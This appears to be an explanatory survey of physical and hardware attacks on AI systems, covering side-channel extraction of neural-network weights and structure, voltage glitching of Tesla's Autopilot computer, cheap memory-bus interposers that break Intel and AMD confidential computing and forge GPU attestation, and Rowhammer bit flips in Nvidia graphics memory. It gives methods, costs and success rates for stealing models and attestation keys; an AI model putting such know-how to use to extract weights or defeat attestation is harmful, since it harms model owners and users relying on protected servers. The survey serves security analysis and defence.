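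A chip can leak secrets even when its software is secure. Side-channel attacks infer them from the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, which change with the data it processes. In fault injection, attackers disturb the chip, for example by briefly lowering its supply voltage, to try to cause an error they can exploit. Cheap tools have been enough for some serious fault attacks, but the main experiments that read weights from fast chips used laboratory instruments.

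### Why fast chips are hard to measure

By 2016, researchers had spent two decades extracting cryptographic keys from smartcards and other small devices through side channels. In their review *Physical Key Extraction Attacks on PCs*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016) asked whether such attacks would also work on ordinary computers, and what they would require "in time, equipment, expertise, and physical access".

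PCs are electrically noisy, and an attacker rarely gets hours alone with somebody else's laptop. PC processors are also fast, and the usual techniques need an instrument whose bandwidth (the range of frequencies it can record) is greater than the chip's clock rate. For a processor running at several gigahertz, that means expensive, delicate laboratory equipment and a lot of storage and computing power.

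Genkin and colleagues got around this by sending the computer encrypted messages designed so that a single bit of the secret key changed the innermost loop of the decryption software. The loop ran so many times that the difference lasted long enough for a slow instrument to pick up. A bandwidth of 50 kilohertz was enough, even for processors running at several gigahertz. A loop of wire and a cheap USB radio receiver could capture a usable signal in seconds. An ordinary phone placed 30 cm away could extract a 4,096-bit key within an hour from the noise made by the computer's electronics.

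An attacker who understood the software well enough therefore did not need the expensive instrument. But the trick relied on how one program, GnuPG, did its arithmetic, and later versions of GnuPG added defences against it. The attacker also needed at most a few thousand bits, each of which affected a long stretch of the computation. A neural network can have millions of weights, many of which affect only brief operations, and there is no obvious way to make the effect of each weight last as long.

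### Measuring one weight at a time

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) applied the older smartcard methods to neural networks on two slow microcontrollers. The attacker owns a copy of the device and knows the inputs. To find a weight, the attacker tries many candidate values, multiplies each by the known inputs, and counts the ones in the binary results. The chip's emission rises with that count, so the correct candidate's counts best match the recorded emissions.

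The team used a laboratory oscilloscope and a small electromagnetic probe, and opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. The device also signalled when each computation started and stopped, which a commercial product might not do. In tests with 1,000 recordings each, they recovered weights to within about 0.01, in one case getting 0.890625 instead of 0.89. A cryptographic key with an error like that would be useless, but a neural network usually still works, so in this respect weights are an easier target than keys.

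The team could also see the network's structure in the recording and count the neurons. They identified the activation function, which transforms a neuron's output, by how long it took to run. The simplest took about 6 microseconds and the slowest took 814. However, the example networks had only five or six neurons in each hidden layer.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attempted the same on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers that run AI models in products such as cameras and drones. The boards' graphics processors ran at 920 and 625 megahertz, compared with 20 and 84 for the earlier microcontrollers. They also did many calculations in parallel, and their timing varied between runs.

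The attack works because a chip can't add up a long list of products in one step. It computes a series of partial sums:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is a known input, *w*ⱼ is an unknown weight and *s*ⱼ is the running total. If the attacker knows the previous total, only the weight is unknown. The attacker tries each possible value, predicts how many bits will change as the chip replaces the old total with the new one, and looks for the prediction that matches the emissions. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

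The researchers saw no leakage when they took fewer than 5 billion samples per second, which is only about five samples per clock cycle at 920 megahertz. They used an oscilloscope running at 10 billion samples per second and found no improvement at 20 billion. An instrument this fast probably costs more than 10,000 euros, which would put it in ENISA's specialised class.

Even with this equipment, recovering some weights took up to 20 million recordings. The number required grows roughly with the square of the noise, so a weight that needs 20 million recordings instead of 1,000 probably has a signal about 140 times weaker relative to the noise. Making the recordings took ten days on the older board, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took six minutes to calculate.

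Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. At six minutes each, this would take one machine about 40 days, and a million weights would take more than 11 years. Several machines can share the work, and the team thought a well-funded company or government could extract a whole model, though the team itself could not. On the newer board, they recorded for only a day but extracted 316 parameters. From the second layer on, its processor combined four 8-bit weights in each step, so the attacker had to consider about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. An attacker who chooses the inputs could set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight, but the team had not shown that this works in deeper layers.

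The measurements required a laboratory, but the team did the calculations on consumer hardware. Its gaming graphics card typically ran the analysis ten times faster than existing software did on a desktop processor.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of these attacks, cites BarraCUDA as evidence that even commercial, closed-source graphics platforms are vulnerable. The attack does show that these platforms can leak information, but it is weaker evidence of model theft, because the team recovered only a small part of one network, whose weights it had set at random. Larger processors would be harder to attack. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attack on a data-centre card might need several probes at once, which would raise the cost.

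### Structure is easier to read than weights

An attacker who only wants the network's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, can use much simpler equipment. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* describes recovering much of this with a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable. The card runs the layers one after another, and each leaves a pattern in the signal that lasts far longer than a single multiplication, so the attacker doesn't need to see individual clock cycles.

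In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered a network's structure in much more detail than the $3 method, which they say gave the detailed settings of only one type of layer. They attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs AI models in small devices, and rebuilt the hidden network one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran about 5,500 possible versions on the chip, recorded the emissions, and kept the version that best matched the recording of the hidden network. They then held that layer fixed and moved on to the next.

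This took about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for the smallest of the 18 networks the team tested and a month for the largest. Average accuracy was 99.91 percent, and the errors were small, such as 963 nodes in a layer instead of 965. But the team assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers fed into certain junctions, because the emissions did not always reveal this.

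The attacker also had generous access. They could load other models onto the same device, and the board indicated when each computation began. This was possible because the target was a development board, but the maker of a security camera could block both. The attack used a motorised probe station, a high-end oscilloscope and a device that recognised patterns in the signal in real time. Keysight's *Case Study* (2025) presents the work as an example of what the company's commercial side-channel tools can do.

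| | Batina and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues | Kurian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Two microcontrollers | Two Nvidia Jetson boards | Google Edge TPU |
| Recovered | Structure and weights of small networks | Weights from one or two layers | Structure only |
| Instruments | Laboratory oscilloscope and probe | Very fast oscilloscope and probe | Automated probe station |
| Access | Own copy, opened chip, known inputs | Own copy, heatsink removed, known structure and inputs | Own copy, heatsink removed, freedom to run other models |
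| Time | 1,000 recordings per weight tested | Up to 12 days, then 6 minutes per weight | 3 hours per layer |
| Accuracy | Within about 0.01 | Exact values for the parameters recovered | 99.91% on average |

Batina and colleagues presented their attacks as demonstrated on both microcontrollers, but Kurian and colleagues, in their summary of earlier work, list the extraction of weights from the faster one as unsuccessful.

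SciTechDaily reported that TPUXtract could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". That is wrong, because TPUXtract recovers a model's structure but not its weights, and without weights the network can't do anything until somebody trains it. Knowing the structure does make training a substitute cheaper, and BarraCUDA's attacker needs to know it in advance. But TPUXtract and BarraCUDA attacked different chips, and neither recovered a complete model.

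A side channel can also threaten the people who use a device. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a network's inputs from the Edge TPU's emissions. On a medical or biometric device, those inputs could be images of a patient or a face.

### A fault attack needs only one success

Fault injection equipment varies even more in price. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) cites attacks on the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors that used a $30 circuit board to disturb the voltage. It estimates that a typical electromagnetic set-up costs about $30,000 and a laser $100,000, although one team had built a working laser system for under $500. X-ray equipment that can target a single transistor costs millions of dollars.

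More expensive equipment mostly adds precision. A voltage drop affects a large part of the chip at once, while a laser can change a chosen bit. Whether that precision is worth the money depends on the fault the attacker needs. If the chip only has to skip one security check, an imprecise tool may be enough, because the attacker can keep trying until it works. Someone reading weights through a side channel, however, must measure every weight well enough to identify it.

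A cheap tool can also draw attention to a technique that researchers have neglected. In *Low-Cost Body Biasing Injection (BBI) Attacks on WLCSP Devices*, O'Flynn (2020) suggested that few people had studied body biasing injection, which applies a voltage to the back of a chip, because the equipment was expensive and exposing the chip took effort. He designed a $15 tool and used it on a type of chip whose back is already exposed. A lack of published attacks may therefore reflect researchers' budgets more than the chip's security.

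### When the owner is the attacker

In December 2023, three doctoral students from TU Berlin presented a voltage attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the announcement of their talk, they gained full control of the system and could extract its code and user data. They also obtained the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

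The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* emphasized how easy the attack was, noting that the students spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer. Notebookcheck's *Tesla's Autopilot hacked by German students* put the tools at 600 euros and more sensibly added that the attack also required time and specialist knowledge. The team had already broken AMD's security processor, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, and very few people could have done the same with 600 euros of tools.

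The attack requires taking the computer out of the car and working on its circuit board. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*, citing *Der Spiegel*, says the research took place under controlled conditions. A stranger's parked car is an unlikely target, but the attacker may well be the car's owner, who has unlimited access, no need to hide and perhaps a spare board to practise on. In that case, the victim is the manufacturer. In an earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system, the same researchers temporarily switched on features that owners normally have to pay for.

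Owners can also have better reasons to extract data, such as investigating a crash. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* report on a lawsuit in which Tesla said it could not find the data from a crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found key data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. The case was separate from the Berlin research, but Chaos Computer Club similarly argues that the security that protects Tesla's code from competitors also keeps crash investigators from accessing camera recordings.

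In a follow-up, *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the newer Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. They found no new protection against the method. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, a rate of under 0.5 percent. But the equipment, controlled by a hobbyist microcontroller board, made 33 attempts per second, so it succeeded about every six seconds on average.

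The follow-up also shows how a fault attack might recover the weights without measuring them. Tesla sends the weights to the car encrypted, and the car's computer decrypts them only inside the protected memory of its AI processor. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight encryption key among the secrets that an attacker can extract, and conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular. Their slides are good evidence that the key can be extracted, but they do not show a decrypted model, so it is a plausible inference that the weights can be recovered too. If so, an attacker could recover the whole model with a few hundred euros' worth of tools, which BarraCUDA's much more expensive measurements could not do on a different chip.

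The deepest keys in the system appear to be safe, because the hardware uses them without exposing them to software. The researchers recommend handling other keys the same way wherever possible.

### Circuits that stay in the victim's device

For the Tesla attack, cheap tools were convenient but not essential. An owner who borrowed a 6,000-euro instrument would get the same data. Price and size matter much more when the attacker hides the equipment in the victim's device.

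Researchers have studied this threat with malicious replacement parts for phones. A repair shop might unknowingly fit a screen that contains a fault-injection circuit. The attacker doesn't need to hold the phone during the attack, but can't expect to get the circuit back. The circuit has to fit inside the part, run on the little power available there and be cheap enough to lose. It also has to work without anyone adjusting it, whereas the Berlin team could tune its equipment on the bench. A demonstration with a laboratory laser could not test whether a circuit can meet any of these requirements.

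In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues put a malicious circuit in the chip itself. The circuit reads the weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi signal, one byte per transmission. The attacker needs only a suitable receiver within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors. With a fast, stable connection, the largest model they tested leaked in under two hours. The circuit has to be small to avoid detection, and it increased the logic used in their prototype by only about 1 percent.

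This attack replaces the probe and the fast oscilloscope with a radio board, but it requires far more access, because the attacker must be the chip's designer or manufacturer, or have its cooperation. The prototype had no AI processor, so the team supplied the weights from outside. The experiment is decent evidence that the radio link works, but weaker evidence that a factory could secretly add such a circuit to a real product.

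### The best attack and the cheapest attack

People who design chip protections need to know about the best laboratory attack, because poor instruments can make a leaking chip look safe. In BarraCUDA, the researchers would have seen no leakage with a slower oscilloscope. On the newer Jetson board, their usual probe detected a signal from the graphics processor near some components beside the chip, but not above the chip's surface. A probe for higher frequencies picked up exploitable signals above the chip as well. A laboratory with only the first probe might have approved a shield in the wrong place. Breier and Hou give a similar reason for the popularity of lasers in certification laboratories, which often find it useful to assume a motivated and highly capable attacker.

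Designers can also use good measurements to decide what to change. Horvath and colleagues point out that the running total starts at zero, which lets an attacker guess the first weight by itself. If it started at another secret number from the same network, the attacker would have to guess both together, with up to 65,536 times as many combinations for 16-bit numbers. Doing the multiplications in a random order or mixing the data with random values would also help, but these defences can slow the chip down.

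A company that wants to put its model in a camera needs to know the easiest way for somebody to steal it. If that is a cheap voltage attack on the encryption key, better shielding makes little difference. Nvidia responded to BarraCUDA by recommending guidelines that prevent physical access, but this advice is of limited use to a company that sells its cameras to the public.

Even so, the cheapest attack isn't always the one that matters most to the buyer. If every camera contains the same model, one competitor with a good laboratory is enough of a threat, because the model, like a shared smartcard key, has to be stolen only once. A 600-euro attack with clear instructions is the bigger worry if owners want to unlock features they haven't paid for.

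## A 50-dollar circuit against encrypted server memory

The Berlin students could take Tesla's computer apart because they had bought one. A company that runs its AI model on a rented server has to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the machine at any time. To protect such customers, chipmakers offer confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote user which software it is running. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection on Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the server.

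### What confidential computing protects

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE) or an enclave. It can hold a single program, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, as in Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts whatever it sends from this area to memory using keys that the server's operating system never has.

The proof is called attestation. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user checks the signature before sending any secrets. Anyone who steals such a key can sign a convincing proof for any software on any machine.

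Nvidia has extended this arrangement to the graphics processors that do most of the computation in AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the link between the main processor and the graphics card is encrypted, and that the card produces its own attestation report. The protection covers the model's weights, users' prompts and the model's answers while the model is running.

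AI providers use encrypted server memory because it lets them run a model in somebody else's data centre while hiding the model and the users' conversations from the operator. The slowdown is also small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7 percent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

### Why the encryption repeats itself

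Intel gained this speed by giving up a protection in the original SGX, for PCs, which could detect whether somebody had altered the encrypted memory or put back an old copy. To do this, the processor had to consult a tree of counters on each access. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, explains that the company dropped the tree on large servers because it slowed programs down and used too much memory.

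The old design also protected very little memory. In 2019 the largest protected area on any Intel processor had 93.5 usable megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so the older design could not have held it.

The server version encrypts each block of memory like this:

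*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *D*)

*D* is the data, *a* is its address in memory, *K* is a secret key and *C* is the encrypted result. The formula has no random number or counter, so the same data at the same address always produces the same *C*, and the processor can't distinguish a fresh *C* from an old one.

An attacker can exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot. A passive interposer copies the traffic to a recording instrument. An attacker who knows what certain values look like when encrypted can then recognise them when they appear again. An active interposer changes the traffic, for example by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker bring back old data.

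An attacker can recognise encrypted values only when there are few possibilities. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, each with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody could compile a dictionary of every possible prompt or set of weights. Some signing software, however, repeatedly fetches one entry from a short table, and which entry it fetches each time reveals part of the signing key. An attacker can therefore use a passive interposer to steal an attestation key, even though the device would be nearly useless for reading most other data.

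### Three attacks in 2025

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Intel's servers also check at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place, because, as Johnson and colleagues admitted, no hardware could detect such an overlap while the server was running. The new interposer creates the overlap only after start-up. TU Graz's talk announcement, *Past the Perimeter* (2026), notes that this defeated even the defences added after BadRAM.

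On Intel servers, the team could read and write SGX memory at will. All enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so when the researchers replayed a victim's encrypted data into their own enclave, the processor decrypted it. On AMD servers, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a tampered one was starting. The processor then attested that the tampered machine was genuine.

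WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a passive interposer and second-hand electronics to extract an SGX attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took 45 minutes.

Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), published on 22 October, said the attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. On 28 October, however, Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail, in which the WireTap researchers had extended their method to DDR5 and also broken TDX.

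| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | Third-generation Xeon (SGX) | Third-generation Xeon (SGX) | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX) |
| AMD processors | SEV-SNP on DDR4 | None | Zen 5 EPYC (SEV-SNP) |
| Stated cost | Under 50 euros | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Physical access | Board in a memory slot | Board in a memory slot, connected to an analyser | Board in a memory slot, connected to an analyser |
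| Result on Intel | Read and wrote protected memory | Extracted an attestation key | Extracted the key that certifies attestation keys |
| Result on AMD | Falsified attestation | Not attacked | Extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

Intel lists which of its processor models TEE.fail affects. Chuang and colleagues say they took their own measurements on fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 systems. The Intel machine they took the key from had "UpToDate" status, so a user who checked that the server was fully patched would still have trusted it.

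The AMD result is narrower. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, but the feature doesn't hide the traffic on the wires. The team used that traffic to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library. This shows that secrets can leak from a protected AMD machine, but only Battering RAM forged AMD's attestation.

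### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia's proofs

TEE.fail affected Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking an Nvidia chip. The researchers took a genuine attestation report from a graphics card in a different computer and presented it as their own. This worked because they had already forged the Intel half of the proof.

Normally, the user trusts the virtual machine because of Intel's signature, and trusts the virtual machine to check the graphics card attached to it. With a stolen Intel key, the attacker can vouch for a machine that has no protection, and that machine can pass on an authentic report from any graphics card, even one in another computer.

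Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications inside TDX. They broke two dstack applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. A user of the chat application could have verified the proofs and then typed a private question that the machine's operator could read.

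A developer that sends its weights to any server with valid proofs seems to face the same danger, although the team did not demonstrate stealing a commercial model.

This kind of interposer could not read the graphics card's own memory. Nvidia's data-centre cards have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot to put a board in. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to keep users' data separate on shared AI servers, relies on this memory being "resistant to common physical attack tools".

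That resistance matters a great deal because the memory isn't encrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are stored as plain text behind access controls, since encrypting them would slow down every calculation too much. Protection against physical attack therefore depends on the connections being hard to reach. The connections to server memory turned out to be easy to reach with a cheap board, although many people had assumed otherwise.

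### The $170,000 instrument

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already tapped the memory of an Intel enclave with professional equipment in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They attacked the older, better-protected version of SGX. They couldn't read the data directly, but the addresses were unencrypted, and their pattern revealed most of the sensitive data in a spell checker and a database program.

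Chuang and colleagues surveyed the commercial analysers that could record such traffic and found one that cost $170,000. They use that figure as their point of comparison but call it "vastly overestimated". Their own limit of $1,000 cut the price by a factor of at least 170.

This comparison is a little unfair to the older work, because the same survey listed two other analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and an attacker might have needed one for only a few weeks. Measured against the cheaper rental, the saving is smaller but still useful, at a factor of about 6.5 or more. The 2019 prices don't support Keysight's claim that tapping memory once required "million-dollar equipment".

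The cheap equipment also does less. The $170,000 analyser could store about 14 seconds of continuous address traffic. WireTap had to slow the memory down so that its old analyser could keep up. TEE.fail could watch only one memory channel on a server that needs 16, so the researchers worked out how the processor spreads data across its memory and altered the operating system to steer the right data to that channel. Genkin and colleagues had similarly used their knowledge of a PC's software to make up for a slow instrument.

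Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists can build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That is believable for the board, but hobbyists would have a hard time inventing the rest of the attack. Repeating an attack is easier. The Battering RAM team, for example, published everything needed to build its interposer, according to SecurityWeek.

Under ENISA's price limits, the $170,000 analyser is specialised equipment, and everything used in 2025 is probably standard. The stated costs don't seem to include a server to practise on, which could easily cost more than the tools.

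### The argument over scope

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

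The best argument for the vendors is that they disclosed these weaknesses in advance. A table in the 2021 Intel paper, published four years before these attacks, shows that the server version of SGX has no protection against hardware attacks that alter or replay memory. A footnote adds that the server version keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it. Battering RAM replays memory, and WireTap and TEE.fail rely on observing it as it changes.

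But the same paper also explains that the product is meant for cloud companies that would like to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", whether on purpose or through a security breach. A cloud company that wanted to reveal data on purpose could send somebody to the server. The footnote therefore excludes part of the protection described in the introduction, and far more customers will have heard about that protection than will have read the footnote.

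Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, similarly explains that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, and can keep a cloud provider from seeing what it computes. KU Leuven's researchers describe the technology as a shield "even from the cloud provider itself".

Describing the commercial services more modestly would solve some of the problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls them "collaboration products" between chipmakers and cloud operators, in which the chipmaker protects against hostile software and the operator keeps people away from the hardware. This is still useful against attackers who break in over the network and administrators who never enter the building, but the customer has to trust the operator, at least about who can open the server.

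The researchers reply, in part, that physical attacks can be cheap. Chuang and colleagues point out that companies using TEEs have often dismissed these attacks as requiring a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment, a claim the experiments refute. Keysight similarly argues that excluding physical attacks made sense when they were very expensive, but no longer does now that graduate students can afford them.

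### Who benefits from a lower price

The vendors are right about an outsider who can't enter the data centre, because that attacker can't reach the memory slots whether the board costs 50 euros or 170,000.

The low price is nearly as irrelevant for the cloud company itself. A business that spends billions on data centres, or an intelligence agency, could always have bought the $170,000 analyser. For customers who fear that the operator or a government will deliberately read their data, excluding physical attacks was already a problem in 2021, and the cheap demonstrations only made it better known.

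The price matters more for an individual insider. KU Leuven's researchers mention data-centre maintenance staff, who may have brief access but no budget. A technician can't easily borrow a $170,000 instrument to commit a crime, and probably wouldn't want to leave one attached to a server. A small board is easier to carry and cheap enough to lose. The researchers add that the attack leaves no trace.

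Even a technician who can afford the equipment still needs skill and opportunity. Fitting a board in a memory slot generally means shutting down the server, which somebody may notice, although servers also go down for repairs. WireTap and TEE.fail also need an analyser beside the machine. The attacker must also control software on the server, which a technician who replaces faulty memory modules may not.

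The low price makes the biggest difference to attackers who own the server. Some blockchain projects let anybody join with their own machine, anywhere in the world, as long as it passes attestation. The owner has unlimited, unsupervised access to the machine but may have only a few thousand dollars to spend. The only obstacles to an attack are its price and the skill it requires, as they were for the owner of a Tesla.

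Secret Network, for example, runs private contracts on many people's computers and protects them with one master key that all its validators share. The TEE.fail team extracted a private key from one node's enclave and could use it to obtain the master key for the network, which had a market value of about $57 million. They also showed how a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, could see other people's transactions early and profit from them without detection.

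A stolen attestation key also endangers users of guarded data centres. Each Intel machine has its own key, so in theory one theft compromises only one machine. But a remote user who receives a proof can't tell whether the key behind it was stolen, so a thief can buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as a trustworthy host. Physical security at a reputable data centre protects only the customers whose data really goes there, and ordinary attestation doesn't verify where it goes. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes this point about confidential virtual machines in general, since a user who reaches one over the network can't verify where it is or who runs it.

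This is the strongest reason to reject a blanket exclusion of physical attacks. Vendors can reasonably tell customers to choose a host with good physical security, but customers then need a way to check that they have reached that host.

### From processor proofs to trusted buildings

Most of the changes since then address that problem. The encryption itself is hard to repair. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with a microcode update. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* (2026) still described new hardware inside the processor as necessary for a real fix.

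Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that checks whether memory has been altered. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It shouldn't help much against TEE.fail, because that attack uses a passive interposer, which doesn't alter memory.

Intel also advises customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. A platform's owner can help by showing which platform certificates it holds, so that customers can link a proof to a known company. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. *Proof of Cloud* proposes comparing the virtual machine's attestation with measurements from a separate security chip in the host, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine should endorse it.

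A list of approved processors would stop a thief from using a key extracted from an unlisted server at home, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest employee in an approved building.

Designers of AI systems have responded in different ways. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models, excludes memory interposers and swapped graphics cards from its threat model. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which certifies properties of private software, gives the same formal guarantee whoever runs the server, but cites TEE.fail as a reason not to depend on that guarantee. A developer that hosted its own audit could forge the certificate, and a malicious host could steal the developer's work. The paper therefore recommends a neutral third party as host and suggests cloud providers, whose buildings are well guarded and sometimes at undisclosed addresses.

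That is sensible advice for most software. It is more awkward for AI companies, because some of the largest cloud providers develop competing models.

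## Flipping bits in graphics card memory

The attacks on encrypted server memory required somebody to open the machine and fit a circuit board. Since 2025, researchers have also corrupted the memory of graphics cards by running a program on them. The attacker can work remotely and needs only permission to run code on the card, which cloud companies sell to anyone.

In this attack, the commodity hardware is the target. An attacker can practise on a graphics card bought from a shop, then run the attack on the victim's own card. Under ENISA's rules, a graphics card would count as standard equipment and add at most 3 points to the attack's score.

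### How one row of memory disturbs another

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it makes the cells in nearby rows leak a little faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit between 0 and 1. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers first reported it publicly in 2014, in computers' main memory.

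Permission checks don't prevent these bit flips, because the attacker's program only opens rows it is allowed to use. Memory makers therefore added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers evade it by opening many others as decoys.

### Eight flips and a ruined model

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. The researchers tested three Nvidia cards. The RTX A6000, for workstations, and the RTX 3080, in a laptop, both use GDDR6, a type of memory designed for graphics. The A100, a data-centre card, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The researchers tested four banks, or sections of memory, on each card for about 30 hours per bank, and found eight flips on the A6000 and none on the other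 two.

Eight flips in about half a gigabyte is very few, but one can be enough to ruin a neural network. The models in the experiment stored each weight *w* in 16 bits, as

*w* = ±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

where *e* is a whole number up to 31 and *f* a whole number up to 1,023. The highest bit of *e* is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as large, so a weight of 0.01 turns into about 655.

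The team tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models. Two flips hit the highest bit of *e*, and both reduced the accuracy of every model to 0.12 percent or less. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent with one flip and to 0.02 percent with the other. The other two flips hit *f*, where they could change a weight by at most about 6 percent, and accuracy barely changed.

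These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per flip, with the model in a different place in memory each time. The worst result is a fair measure because an attacker can also try repeatedly, and about eight attempts were typically enough with one of the damaging flips. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the flips hit the bit that would have caused it.

The attack requires fairly restrictive conditions. The attacker and the victim have to take turns using the same card, with its error correction turned off. The victim's software also has to use a memory manager that immediately reuses memory the attacker has just released. The attack makes the model suddenly get almost everything wrong, which its owner would probably notice.

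### From a broken model to a captured computer

Lin and colleagues suggested a more dangerous target for future work, the card's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. A flip in the right place can give a program access to its own page table, and the program can then give itself access to everything else on the card. In April 2026, three teams published attacks that did this, and all three papers appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

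The next barrier is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), a component that can restrict which parts of the computer's main memory a graphics card can access. Two of the three attacks work only when the IOMMU is off, but that is the default setting, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used a program with no special privileges to read and write all of the computer's main memory. The attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, but the attacker first has to search the victim's card for a usable bit flip. On the vulnerable cards, the team found an average of 4.65 flips per hour, and only 9.2 percent of all the flips were suitable. An attacker could therefore expect to search for over two hours to find a usable one.

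*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also reached main memory with the IOMMU off, and gained root access, or full control of the computer. It flipped bits on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, and is the only one of these attacks demonstrated on a consumer product.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained root access with the IOMMU on. They corrupted data that Nvidia's driver was allowed to share with the card and trusted without checking. According to Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, this step exploits bugs in the driver (The Hacker News, 2026). Nvidia could presumably fix those bugs with an update, which would restore the IOMMU's protection, though attackers could still flip bits in the card's memory.

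| Attack | Cards with flips | Error correction | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Root access |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root access |

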